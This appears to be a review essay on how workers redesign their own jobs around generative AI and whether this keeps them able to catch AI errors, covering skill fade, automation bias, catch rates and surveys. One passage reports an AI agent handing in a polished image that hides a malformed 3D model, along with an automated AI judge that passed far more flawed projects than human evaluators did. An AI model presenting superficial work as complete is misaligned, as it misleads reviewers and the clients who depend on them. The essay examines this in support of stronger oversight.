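# Worker-Led Job Crafting Around AI and Human Oversight

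## What job crafting, human oversight and skill fade mean

Job crafting means changing one's own job without being told to. Employees take on some tasks and drop others, choose whom to deal with, or come to see their work differently. Since generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request) arrived in offices, job crafting has also included deciding which tasks to give to the AI, which to keep, and how closely to check its output.

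One team of fact-checkers used to do a lot of tedious reading to find out which stories were spreading. The team now collects the top 200 headlines of the last 24 hours from a list of sites and runs them through ChatGPT, which summarizes the main narratives and extracts the names of people and places. The team gets the results by email every six hours. *Generative AI & Changing Work* (Law and Varanasi, 2025) cites this example in its review of 23 studies of how people in 18 occupations had changed their own work around such tools.

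An experienced fact-checker may well notice if the summary attaches a rumor to the wrong politician. But if it leaves out a story, only someone who still looks at the headlines could find the omission, because nothing in the email shows it. The team has saved hours of reading, but it may not have kept the ability to tell when ChatGPT has failed. The same concern applies to an analyst who lets an AI write first drafts and does only the final check. When do roles that workers design for themselves leave them able to catch an AI's errors, and when do they leave the judgment to the tool? No study appears to have measured both how people redesigned their jobs and how well they then caught errors, so the answer has to come from evidence on each step separately.

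### Job crafting and its types

*Crafting a Job* (Wrzesniewski and Dutton, 2001) defined job crafting as the "physical and cognitive changes individuals make" to the boundaries of their tasks and working relationships. In task crafting, a worker changes the number, scope or type of tasks. Relational crafting changes how much or how well the worker deals with other people, as when some hospital cleaners began to look after patients and their families. Cognitive crafting changes how the worker sees the job but not the duties themselves, as when nurses come to see their work as advocacy for a patient rather than a series of technical procedures.

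All three forms of job crafting occur in work with AI. The fact-checkers' email is an example of task crafting. A designer who asks a chatbot what they would once have asked a colleague is crafting relationships, and may lose the colleague's check on their work. A writer who starts to think of the job as editing machine drafts has crafted it cognitively, perhaps before any duty has formally changed.

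Tims and Bakker (2010), in *Job crafting*, found the original definition too general for measuring what people do, and redefined job crafting in terms of job demands and job resources. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained physical or mental effort and so wear people down, such as heavy time pressure. Resources, such as autonomy, feedback and a supportive boss, help a worker reach goals, cope with demands or grow. Under this definition, a job crafter is someone who changes the level of either on their own initiative. This definition led to a 21-item questionnaire, which Tims, Bakker and Derks-Theunissen (2012), in *Development and validation of the job crafting scale*, checked partly by comparing workers' answers with their colleagues' ratings.

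Later researchers divided these behaviors into approach and avoidance crafting. Approach crafting adds something the worker wants, such as learning, support or harder tasks. Avoidance crafting removes something unwanted, commonly mentally tiring work. AI blurs this distinction a little because the same act of delegation (giving a task, or part of one, to AI, with or without checking the result) can serve either purpose. A fact-checker who delegates work and spends the saved hours on a difficult investigation is approach crafting, while a colleague who delegates the same work and simply reads less is avoidance crafting. Willemsen, Hopp and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived AI support and work outcomes*, expected that workers who find AI supportive would have less need for avoidance crafting, but recognized that such workers might instead do more of it because they can easily give exhausting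 tasks to a chatbot.

Workers doing either kind of crafting may or may not check the output. Avoidance crafting is a particular worry because checking is itself mentally tiring. Law and Varanasi found that people who delegated work to generative AI took on "AI managerial labor", the new work of monitoring and refining its output. A worker who redesigns the job to escape tedium may start by delegating the reading and later stop verifying the output, because verification has become the tedious part.

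Job crafting also differs from redesign ordered by management. An insurer that installs a claims tool and instructs its staff to review every recommendation has redesigned their jobs. It is job crafting if a claims handler starts, unasked, to have a chatbot read the files and then opens only the pages it mentions. Many cases mix the two, as when a firm buys the software and leaves employees to work out how to use it. For oversight, the important difference is who knows about the arrangement. Tims and Bakker stress that crafters do not negotiate their changes with a supervisor, who probably never notices them. They cite an interview study in which 78% of 105 employees reported at least one attempt at job crafting, usually without a supervisor's knowledge. A company may therefore believe that an employee is still reading the files after the employee has stopped.

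Wrzesniewski and Dutton, who introduced the idea of job crafting, called it neither good nor bad in itself. They warned that it may expose an organization to legal trouble or damage employees' capacity to do the job well. They wrote this two decades before ChatGPT, but the warning closely fits job crafting around AI.

### What human oversight requires

Human oversight here means a person's real ability to notice that an AI system is wrong and to correct or stop it, which is a stricter standard than having a person somewhere in the process. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a group of computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers, give the most careful account of this ability in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They wrote it as the European Union was completing its AI Act, which mandates human oversight of high-risk systems. They take the purpose of oversight to be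 reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions that a person must meet.

- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer cannot, and neither can someone with what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options: a stop button that does not work, or objections that the organization ignores by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to know what would reduce it. For the analyst this has two parts, getting at the sources behind a draft and having the expertise to see that they do not support it.
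- **Self-control.** The person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles on uneventful days will drift off, however well they understand the vehicles.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. Conflicting duties can spoil this. A personnel manager who must both fill posts with the best-looking candidates and guard against unfair rankings has a motive to let some unfairness pass.

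The overseer needs the relevant information, the skill to see the error, the time and motive to look, and the authority to act. Time affects several of these requirements, because a reviewer with only seconds to respond may be unable to understand the problem or, in extreme cases, to press the button. Accountability also affects several of them, though less obviously. People who know they must justify a decision may be more attentive, but if only those who override the system have to file a report, agreeing with it becomes the easy choice.

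The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues say that how much of each is enough depends on the setting. They also argue that the first three together amount to moral responsibility. This is awkward for self-designed roles, because an analyst who no longer sees the sources lacks epistemic access and so, by this definition, is not responsible for failing to stop an error in the draft, even if they signed it. The analyst could still be held answerable for deciding to stop looking at the sources, but if they read slightly less each week over several months, they may never have noticed making that decision.

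A person can approve every output and still provide no oversight. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes a test project that asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking image, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that was supposed to lie behind it was crude and malformed. A reviewer had to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry to discover this. An experienced, conscientious reviewer with full authority to reject work would miss the problem if they looked only at the pictures. If they reviewed a hundred such projects this way, they would approve them all, and their catch rate, the share of AI errors that a person finds and corrects before they do harm, would be zero.

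Approvals are therefore poor evidence of oversight. Felt control, a worker's belief that they are in control of AI-assisted work, is also poor evidence, because the reviewer in this example would feel entirely in control.

Job crafting can alter all four conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, links epistemic access to mastery of the work, and self-control to autonomy and a stimulating task, all familiar features of a good job. It adds that satisfying work may make fitting intentions more likely. A worker who delegates the formatting to AI and keeps the interesting judgments might strengthen all of these. But workers who delegate the judgments and only approve the output create a dull monitoring job for themselves.

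### Three reasons a reviewer misses an error

Suppose that three analysts each approve the same AI-written forecast, which contains a serious mistake in its method.

Anna built forecasts by hand for fifteen years but has not built one since the firm bought the software. She could once have spotted the mistake but no longer can. This is skill fade, the loss of an ability through lack of practice.

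Ben joined last year and has only ever worked from AI drafts. He has lost nothing, because he never acquired the skill.

Carla can still build a sound forecast from scratch, and if she had done so this time, she would have seen at once that the AI's version was wrong. Instead, she read the AI's draft, found it plausible and moved on. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it doesn't flag. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They also describe how the output can act as an anchor, as when a judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant becomes more alert to information that fits the score.

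The three failures look identical from the outside. Measuring unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does a task without the AI, partly separates them, because Anna and Ben would do poorly and Carla would do well. Distinguishing Anna from Ben also requires a record of what each could do earlier. Carla's problem appears only when she has a wrong draft in front of her, so a test without the AI would miss it. Researchers who use only one of these measures can easily mistake one failure for another.

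Each person needs a different remedy. Anna needs regular practice without the AI. Ben needs teaching, and probably a period of doing the work himself before he reviews anyone else's. Telling him to be more vigilant would achieve almost nothing, because he does not know what to look for. Carla already forecasts well, so more forecasting practice would do little for her, but the way she reviews has to change. Sterz and colleagues mention two approaches that might help: training that exposes people to the system's errors, and having reviewers reach their own view before they see the AI's answer.

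One of these failures can also lead to another. If Carla keeps accepting drafts for several years without working through the method herself, she may end up in the same position as Anna.

### How often AI work still falls short

All this would matter less if AI rarely made mistakes. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Nearly all the projects had been real commissions or existing professional work, and the median project had taken a human professional 11.5 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its result with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent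 passed on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, the highest rate in the results table of *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its new model, was 41.3%. The next best model reached 21.3%.

So the leading agent still fails on nearly six projects in ten. This figure covers whole projects done without human help, so it doesn't indicate how often ChatGPT botches a summary of headlines, which is a far easier task. It does show that professional work by an AI can look finished but often needs to be rejected or repaired, and someone has to be able to tell when it does.

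Handing that job to another AI has not been safe. When the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the index, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25%. Both the model and the judge now have successors. The gap arose because evaluating a project properly means opening the files in professional software and examining them as a client would, and the judge was weak at that.

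Better AI can also make it harder for the overseer to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely when a system works reliably, because it is then rational to turn one's attention elsewhere. A reviewer who meets a bad draft only twice a year has to keep reading carefully with almost nothing to show for it, and without the constant reminder that rejecting every second draft would give.

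## What theory predicts

A worker who is free to redesign the job can respond to reliable AI by checking it less closely. Whether workers do so depends partly on what they want when they change their jobs around AI. *Ripples of Change* (Afiouni and Pinsonneault, 2022) proposes that workers want to feel in control again.

### Four responses to a loss of control

Afiouni and Pinsonneault's model begins with a worker who remains accountable for results after an AI system has taken over part of the work. She usually cannot see how the system reached its answer, yet she may have to justify that answer and could be legally liable for it. She therefore needs more control than before but feels she has less. They expect her to redesign her job to close that gap.

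A worker who adapts her job to AI starts with her tasks, because they are closest to the technology. A loan officer, for example, might spend less time screening applications and more time meeting clients. The new mix of tasks needs different skills, so the worker learns some and stops using others. Next, she changes her working relationships by seeking out colleagues who get good results from the AI or who share her distrust of it. Last, she comes to see the job itself as bigger, smaller or much the same. If she still doesn't feel in control, she repeats the process.

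How a worker handles a task she shares with an AI depends on whether she trusts the AI with that task, and on whether she tries to change how the work is done or adapts herself to it. Psychologists call changing the work primary control and adapting to it secondary control. She is more likely to adapt when the AI, or her situation, seems more powerful than she is. The two factors combine to give four responses.

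| Response | Trusts the AI? | Type of control | What the worker does | Expected effect on skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augment | Yes | Primary | Combines the AI's analysis with her own and, in critical tasks, verifies its results where possible | Learns new skills |
| Duplicate | No | Primary | Ignores the AI's result and does its part of the task herself | Exercises existing skills |
| Delegate | Yes | Secondary | Leaves the AI to its part and uses the result | Risks losing unused skills |
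| Withdraw | No | Secondary | Distances herself from the task, mentally or physically | Risks losing unused skills |

Workers who augment also give work to the AI, but those who delegate stay out of the AI's part altogether, which is why Afiouni and Pinsonneault expect deskilling under both delegation and withdrawal. Workers can move between responses. Repeated errors may lead someone who augments to duplicate instead, and a colleague's good experiences may persuade someone who has withdrawn to start delegating.

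The goal of all four responses is a state that Afiouni and Pinsonneault call "human-in-control". They define it as "one's perception of their ability to deliver desired work outcomes" when AI is involved, so it is a feeling of control. Any of the responses can produce it, including withdrawal, so a worker could reach the goal with a catch rate of zero. The theory is meant to explain why people change their jobs, and the process it describes has no check for failed oversight. A worker stops changing her job when she feels in control, and an error that nobody discovers doesn't change that feeling.

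### The radiologist's quick check

Afiouni and Pinsonneault illustrate the model with an imaginary radiologist. An AI system gives her reports on mammograms, with a short rationale for each recommendation. She trusts the reports but quickly checks them herself because the decisions are so important, and her diagnostic errors fall significantly. Because the AI does most of the image analysis, she spends more time with patients and trains with an experienced colleague in interventional radiology, a kind of treatment the AI cannot perform. She comes to see herself as someone who helps to treat cancer patients rather than as an expert reader of images.

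This is approach crafting at its most attractive, and Afiouni and Pinsonneault classify it as augmentation, so their model does not predict deskilling. But her quick check works at first because she has spent years reading mammograms closely, and she now reads few of them that way. Afiouni and Pinsonneault themselves say that people who stop using a skill risk losing it, and her check depends on this one. Learning about procedures probably does little to help her spot a faint abnormality that the AI has missed.

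She may not notice the change, because the AI is usually right and her approvals usually turn out well whether or not she looked carefully. Her error rate fell when the system arrived, which gives her a good reason to feel in control. A colleague who distrusted the AI and read every image from scratch would look inefficient beside her, but would stay in practice.

Radiologists redesign their jobs around AI. In *Me, my work and AI*, Perez, Conway and colleagues (2024) interviewed 54 radiologists, managers and others in the field and found both approach and avoidance crafting, as well as efforts to redefine what it means to be a radiologist.

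A study in a neighboring field gives a better idea of what happens to the check. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed 42 professionals in a hospital system through their first year of using AI to plan radiation treatment. One dosimetrist, a specialist who designs the plans, normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, but after seeing the AI's plan she now often stopped at one or two. A physicist said that the AI's suggestions had all started to look "right" to him, even when they weren't perfect. The plans stayed within acceptable bounds and planning was 15% faster, so the hospital's figures did not reveal the reduced checking. Ehsan and colleagues relied on observation and clinicians' own accounts, and they did not count missed errors. Their evidence shows that experts can come to check less without being told to or deciding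 to, which is the risk for the imaginary radiologist.

### Why a supervisor needs practice

Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that a designer who automates an industrial plant leaves the human operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both tasks need skills that the operator used to practice all day.

Manual skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Monitoring also weakens operators' knowledge, because people best recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Lack of practice does the most harm when an operator has to take over, because something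 has already gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of monitors who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Monitoring is a poor substitute for practice, and people are bad at it. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Having operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough for the decision, the operator has no standard for judging the computer's answer, which is why Bainbridge called monitoring it an "impossible task".

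Some of this applies less to office work. A plant operator may have only minutes to respond, while an analyst can spend an afternoon on a doubtful forecast, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. The argument about practice applies fully to office work, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends it to AI agents.

In Bainbridge's account, the designer automates whatever is possible and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks. Job crafting lets the worker do some of the designing, and a worker might choose better. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Those operators had crafted their jobs toward more practice against management's wishes, whereas the radiologist has crafted hers toward less, and her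 hospital would probably approve.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show why an organization might rationally invest less in training as its automation improves. They model staff who look for errors with the help of an automated checker. As the checker improves, additional human skill catches fewer extra errors while the checker is working, so the organization has less reason to pay for that skill.

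In Gan and Gan's simulation, replacing the weakest checker with the best one raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3%. But the organization with the best checker keeps no routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% where the checker was weakest. The gap narrows to 6 percentage points after ten periods of rebuilding. These figures follow from the parameters chosen for the simulation and do not describe any real workplace. In the model, the organization gives up practice even though it foresees the decline in skill and bears the full loss from every error it misses.

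### When reviewing AI output uses skill

The radiologist would have less to worry about if reviewing itself gave good practice. *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems* (Crowston and Bolici, 2025) models when it might. It divides AI-assisted work into four phases, in which the worker decides whether and how to use the system, gives it an input, assesses the result and accepts or improves it, and uses the result to complete the task. If the task supplies the input and the result is easy to judge and needs little editing, a novice can do nearly as well as an expert, who has no opportunity to use their expertise. Expertise still matters if the result is hard to evaluate or repair.

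They apply the model to eleven sets of results from earlier research and classify six as deskilling, four as maintaining skill and one as upskilling. In one deskilling case, an AI assistant read customers' chats and suggested documents to the support agents. Novice and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more problems per hour, while the most skilled gained very little. In a case that maintained skill, software proposed billing codes for medical records, and human coders had to rule out the wrong ones. Coders with more experience of the task did this faster.

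In the upskilling case, an AI system made the first calls to potential credit card customers and passed the interested ones to human agents, who had the harder job of making the sale. The agents did not review the AI's decisions. The best agents wrote better sales scripts and learned to answer questions that nobody had trained them for. This is close to what the radiologist has done. But the agents improved at selling, which would not help them notice that the AI had wrongly dismissed a good customer.

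Crowston and Bolici use "deskilling" to mean that the work requires less skill, not that a person loses a skill. Most of their cases compare novices with experts over a short period. They leave open whether novices who use such a system learn to do the task alone, and they present their prediction as speculation. So one can use the model to identify reviews that draw on expertise, but not to establish that those reviews keep people skilled over several years.

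On this model, the radiologist's check looks weak. The mammogram supplies the input, the AI's report comes with a plausible rationale, and she usually has nothing to edit. If she marked suspicious areas herself and then had to reconcile her marks with the report, she would use her skill on every image.

### Does it help that workers choose for themselves?

A worker often knows things about the job that a manager writing a review policy does not, including where the AI tends to go wrong. In the hospitals that Ehsan and colleagues studied, one senior oncologist ignored the AI's plans for tricky palliative cases with unusual anatomy. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, argues more generally that people who can tell when an AI is likely to fail can check more selectively and at lower cost.

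Workers may be wrong about where AI fails. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports that people tend to predict an AI's performance as if it were a human's. Workers who do this might check the tasks a person would find hard and miss the AI's mistakes on tasks a person would find easy. Ehsan and colleagues also saw less experienced staff develop a false sense of security, even in complex cases. A worker who checks only the outputs she distrusts will find errors only among those, and each error will seem to confirm her choice of what to check, however many errors there are in the rest.

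Choice may also affect motivation. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes earlier findings that employees with authority over a decision work harder to gather the information for it. A worker who has shaped her own role may similarly care more about doing it well. But she can also choose to stop checking the AI's output, and checking becomes less rewarding as the AI improves. Suppose each check takes ten minutes and catches every error. If one output in ten is wrong, she finds an error every 100 minutes on average. If one in 200 is wrong, finding an error takes more than 33 hours. Bastani and Cachon conclude that organizations must pay more for vigilance as AI becomes more reliable. A worker who checks out of professional pride must also put in more effort for each error she finds.

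The best hope for crafting may be that workers can choose to keep practicing their skills. One clinician in the study by Ehsan and colleagues made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist started a weekly bet in which the team predicted the AI's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a free coffee. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) supports the reasoning behind such habits. In its model, AI use lowers skill and lower skill makes AI more attractive, but enough practice during AI-assisted work breaks this loop.

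People do not always lose skills when they use a tool. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. This is more encouraging for learning than for oversight, because calculators are almost never wrong, so their users seldom have to catch an error.

Only a minority of the clinicians adopted any such habit. People may also misjudge what they gain by giving up practice. According to *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), tasks done with AI can feel shorter because they take less effort. A worker under this illusion will overestimate the time she saves and may delegate more as a result.

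One argument against job crafting is that workers may cut back on checking AI output because it is tiring. This need not do serious harm, since an exhausted reviewer catches little, and dropping the least useful checks could leave more attention for the rest. The outcome depends on whether workers drop checks because they rarely catch errors or because they are tedious.

A more serious objection is that the worker gets the saved hour while a patient or client is harmed by the missed error. Gan and Gan model a similar conflict for organizations. In their model, an organization with the intermediate checker catches 50% of errors when the checker first fails if it bears all the harm from errors, but only 23% if it bears 30% of the harm. Professional liability can narrow the gap, but the organization with the best checker let its skills lapse even though it bore all the harm.

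Workers have their own reason to protect their skills, since they can take them to another employer. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) accordingly model mobile workers as preferring firms whose jobs develop more valuable skills. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) study how using AI could leave workers worse off over their lifetimes than if they had never had it. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) explains their result as a trap that arises when whoever decides how much to use the AI looks less far ahead than the worker does, or when the firm ignores what skill is worth to the worker.

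A worker who designs her own role both makes the decision and owns the skill, which ought to weaken the trap. This seems the best theoretical argument for leaving the choice to workers. But the argument applies only to skills that employers will pay for. If hospitals stop rewarding radiologists for being able to read mammograms unaided, a radiologist's interests diverge from her patients'.

Her choice will also influence other people. Afiouni and Pinsonneault expect workers to imitate the job crafting they see around them. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population whose members copy more successful peers, gain skill through practice and lose it through reliance on AI. In the model, a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can leave the whole population dependent on it even after the advantage ends, because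 each person has lost some of the skill needed to work without it. A team that copies the radiologist might also find it hard to go back.

### The catch rate in numbers

Each of these arguments concerns one or more of three quantities, which together determine the catch rate:

**catch rate = share of errors that fall in reviewed work × chance of noticing × chance of acting**

Local knowledge helps a worker choose which AI outputs to review. Skill and attention affect whether she notices an error. Whether she then rejects the output depends on her authority to do so and her confidence in her own judgment. Her feeling of control affects oversight only if it changes one of these three steps.

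The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that the worker acts on every error she notices, so the chance of acting is 1.

| What the worker reviews | Errors in reviewed work | Chance of noticing | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, at first | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Everything, after skill fade | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% of outputs, errors spread evenly | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| 30% of outputs, which contain 80% of the errors | 80% | 90% | 72% |

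The chance of noticing is higher in the last two rows because a worker with fewer outputs to review can give more time to each. This helps very little if errors are spread evenly, since even a perfect reviewer would then catch only 30% of them. If the worker knows where the errors are, she catches 72%. That is more than the 60% caught by a reviewer with faded skills who reads everything, but less than the 80% that reviewer caught at first. The outputs she selects must contain two-thirds of the errors to match the 60%, and nearly nine-tenths to match the 80%.

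Good selection could also make it easier to stay alert, because the reviewer would encounter errors more often. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors. Someone who reads them all encounters an error in one of every ten outputs on average. A selective reviewer reads 300 outputs that contain 80 of the errors, so more than one in four is wrong. Of the 700 outputs she skips, only one in 35 is wrong.

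Her advantage is fragile. If reading fewer outputs eventually lowers her chance of noticing an error from 90% to 65%, her catch rate falls to 52%, which is worse than that of the faded reviewer who reads everything. If she still has a 90% chance of noticing an error, but an update to the AI changes where it goes wrong so that her selection contains only half of the errors, she catches 45%. Because she would also find fewer errors in the work she reads, she might well conclude that the AI had improved.

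Reviewers can also become less likely to act on the errors they notice. One physicist told Ehsan and colleagues that he sometimes doubted himself even when he disagreed with the AI. If the selective reviewer acted on only half of the errors she noticed, her catch rate would drop from 72% to 36%.

The formula gives all errors equal weight and leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who rejected every output would catch 100% of the errors without separating good outputs from bad ones, so Gan and Gan recommend recording false alarms as well as misses.

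The radiologist still checks every mammogram, so the first quantity is 100%, and her hospital could confirm this from its records. The danger is that she may not notice an error when she checks. The hospital could measure her chance of noticing one only by testing her on images where it already knows the answer.

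## Surveys and interviews with workers who redesign their jobs around AI

Willemsen and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of job crafting research from before generative AI, published in 2017 and 2019. Employees who did more approach crafting tended to be more engaged in their work and to perform better, while those who did more avoidance crafting tended to be less engaged and to perform worse. Employees with more autonomy and other job resources did more approach crafting and less avoidance crafting.

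Recent surveys support the prediction that workers with helpful AI take on more challenges, but contradict the prediction that they feel less need to escape from tiring work. Helpful AI seems to be another job resource, and both effects would be expected if it works like the others. Together, they would be encouraging for oversight.

### AI as a threat and AI as a help

*AI-induced job crafting* (Qiao, 2026) reviews 15 studies, all published between 2022 and 2025, of how employees adapt their jobs to AI. How employees judged AI mattered more than their exposure to it, which was not consistently associated with job crafting. Employees who saw AI as a challenge, for example as a chance to learn, reported more approach crafting, while those who saw it as a threat reported more avoidance crafting or withdrew from their work, often because they feared for their jobs.

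In one hospitality industry experiment using imagined scenarios, people who felt threatened by AI were more inclined to withhold knowledge and less inclined to explore and learn. That could weaken a whole team's oversight, because colleagues learn where a tool fails partly from one another.

The individual studies do not all fit this summary neatly. In one, employees who felt hindered by AI did less job crafting of any kind. Another, which Qiao counts as evidence on avoidance crafting, measured withdrawal with a scale from a 1992 paper about employees' substance use. Qiao also left out studies that looked only for a direct link between AI and job crafting, so the review could hardly assess such links fairly. Qiao rated the risk of bias as unclear in 11 of the 12 quantitative studies and high in the other. Most of the evidence comes from China and Indonesia.

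It is also unclear whether workers who feel threatened by an AI check its work more or less. Afiouni and Pinsonneault expected workers who distrust an AI either to redo its work or to withdraw from the task, which would have opposite effects on the share of its errors they catch. But a worker can also feel threatened by an AI because it is good, and may then see no point in checking it.

In June 2024, Willemsen and colleagues surveyed 695 employees in Germany who used AI for office work or other information work. A third of them used AI for data analysis and 27% used generative AI, while the others used chatbots, document recognition or planning systems. The employees rated how much the AI supported them, for instance by freeing them for more important work. They also filled in a job crafting questionnaire, which included items on approach crafting, such as "I try to learn new things at work",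 and on avoidance crafting, such as "I make sure that my work is mentally less intense".

Employees who found their AI more supportive reported more approach crafting (β = 0.63) and more avoidance crafting (β = 0.30). Willemsen and colleagues had predicted the first result but had expected less avoidance crafting. The coefficients are in standard deviations, so an employee one standard deviation above average in perceived AI support was, other things being equal, about 0.63 standard deviations above average in approach crafting.

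Avoidance crafting appears to have at least two causes. Some employees do it because they find AI threatening, and others because AI makes it easy. Willemsen and colleagues suggest that the second cause applies to the employees they surveyed, some of whom wrote in comment fields that they delegated text generation and turned to creative tasks or to working with their team. The researchers also consider that the same employees may find AI both supportive and threatening.

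Part of the result may come from overlap between the two scales. One item in the AI support scale concerns whether the system relieves employees of tasks they are less inclined to do themselves. Agreeing with that item is close to reporting avoidance crafting, so the scales would probably correlate a little regardless of what people did with their AI.

The bigger problem for oversight is that the job crafting items cover work in general. Suppose one employee has an AI type up her meeting notes, and another has stopped reading the sources behind the AI's reports. Both could fully agree that they make their work mentally less intense, and they would get the same score, even though only the second has lost the means of catching most errors.

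### What avoidance crafting goes with

In the German survey, approach crafting was associated with higher job satisfaction (β = 0.71) and higher perceived productivity (β = 0.72). Avoidance crafting had small negative associations with both (β = −0.16 and −0.10). Employees who did more avoidance crafting also thought more often about leaving (β = 0.42) and reported more burnout (β = 0.20). Willemsen and colleagues therefore suggest training employees to do mainly approach crafting, with a moderate amount of avoidance crafting.

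The two small negative figures appeared only in a model that held approach crafting constant. Taken alone, avoidance crafting had almost no correlation with satisfaction (0.01) or perceived productivity (0.05). Employees who did a lot of one kind of crafting tended to do a lot of the other, so the positive links with approach crafting offset the negative links with avoidance crafting. A worker who drops tiring tasks may feel as productive as anyone if they also take on harder ones, but slightly less productive if they don't.

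Younger employees also reported more avoidance crafting than older ones (β = −0.29 for age). If younger workers are more likely to be still learning the job, they may be avoiding some tasks they need for practice, but Willemsen and colleagues did not ask which tasks they avoided.

### Better ratings from supervisors

Employees reported all of these outcomes themselves. In *Crafting work with AI*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also surveyed supervisors. They studied 485 employees of six companies in central China that provide AI services. Employees first rated how much they adjusted their own work around AI, with items such as "I introduce new approaches to improve my work when working with AI". Two weeks later they rated how well the AI suited them, and two weeks after that their supervisors rated their performance.

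Employees who did more of this crafting got somewhat better ratings, with a correlation of 0.22. In the full statistical model, employees who crafted more felt more strongly that the AI suited them, and those who felt this more strongly got better ratings. Crafting had no other significant link to the ratings. The link between crafting and feeling that the AI suited them was about twice as strong among employees who thought their company's personnel practices were inclusive, for example because the company encouraged people of all backgrounds to make suggestions.

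This is some of the better evidence that crafting a job around AI is associated with good work, because someone other than the crafter judged the work. But felt fit is closer to felt control than to oversight. A reviewer who approves attractive pictures of a bathroom without opening the 3D file behind them could still agree with one of its items, "Interacting with AI feels natural and intuitive to me".

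The supervisors' ratings don't settle the question either. Supervisors rated things like whether a worker always completes the duties in the job description. An employee who passes on an AI's mistakes can complete all of those duties on time until somebody discovers the mistakes.

A minor result of the study was that employees who had used AI for longer felt it suited them slightly less well (a correlation of −0.13). Bao and colleagues suggest that long experience may make people more aware of AI's limitations. If they are right, a small decline in perceived fit could be a sign that oversight is improving. They also advise companies to treat fit as a key indicator of whether their use of AI is working, but a company that did so would count this decline as a failure.

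### Writers who compete with AI

Workers can also see AI as both a help and a competitor. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 professional writers in North America, including copywriters, journalists and technical writers. They measured how much each writer saw generative AI as a collaborator and how much as a rival. Unlike Willemsen and colleagues, they asked specifically about changes the writers had made to their work since generative AI arrived.

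Writers who saw AI as a collaborator reported more approach crafting (β = 0.35) and more avoidance crafting (β = 0.38). This repeats the surprising German result in another country and with a different questionnaire, so the result is less likely to be due to wording. Writers who saw AI as a rival also reported more of both (β = 0.27 and 0.21). Varanasi and colleagues had expected this second group to do mainly approach crafting, reasoning that cutting back would feel like conceding to AI.

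The attitudes differed more in how they related to writers' effort on skills. Varanasi and colleagues asked writers whether they now put more or less effort into developing 21 skills than before they used generative AI. Those who felt more rivalry with AI reported more effort overall (β = 0.23). Seeing AI as a collaborator had no significant link to overall effort and a small positive link to effort on cognitive skills (β = 0.13). The paper's abstract describes collaboration as leading to long-term skill deterioration, but the survey does not show this, because it did not measure skills and collaborators did not report less effort than other writers.

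The largest group, 146 writers, saw AI as both a rival and a collaborator. They reported high productivity and the most effort on their skills, though not clearly more effort than writers who saw AI only as a rival. The 108 writers who saw AI only as a collaborator reported the highest productivity and job satisfaction. These results are weak evidence that some rivalry leads people to work on their skills, because the two attitudes, together with age, sex and education, explained less than 7% of the differences in effort. The groups did not differ reliably on writing skills in particular.

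Rivalry might help oversight in another way, by giving someone who wants to outdo the AI a reason to look for its mistakes. That would strengthen what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. But it could also produce false alarms if a writer starts to reject good drafts because an AI wrote them.

### Which tasks workers hand over

The most worrying result in the survey of writers is that all the groups relied on AI most for tasks in which they were not experts, along with tasks they found difficult, repetitive or inessential. They relied on it least where they considered themselves experts.

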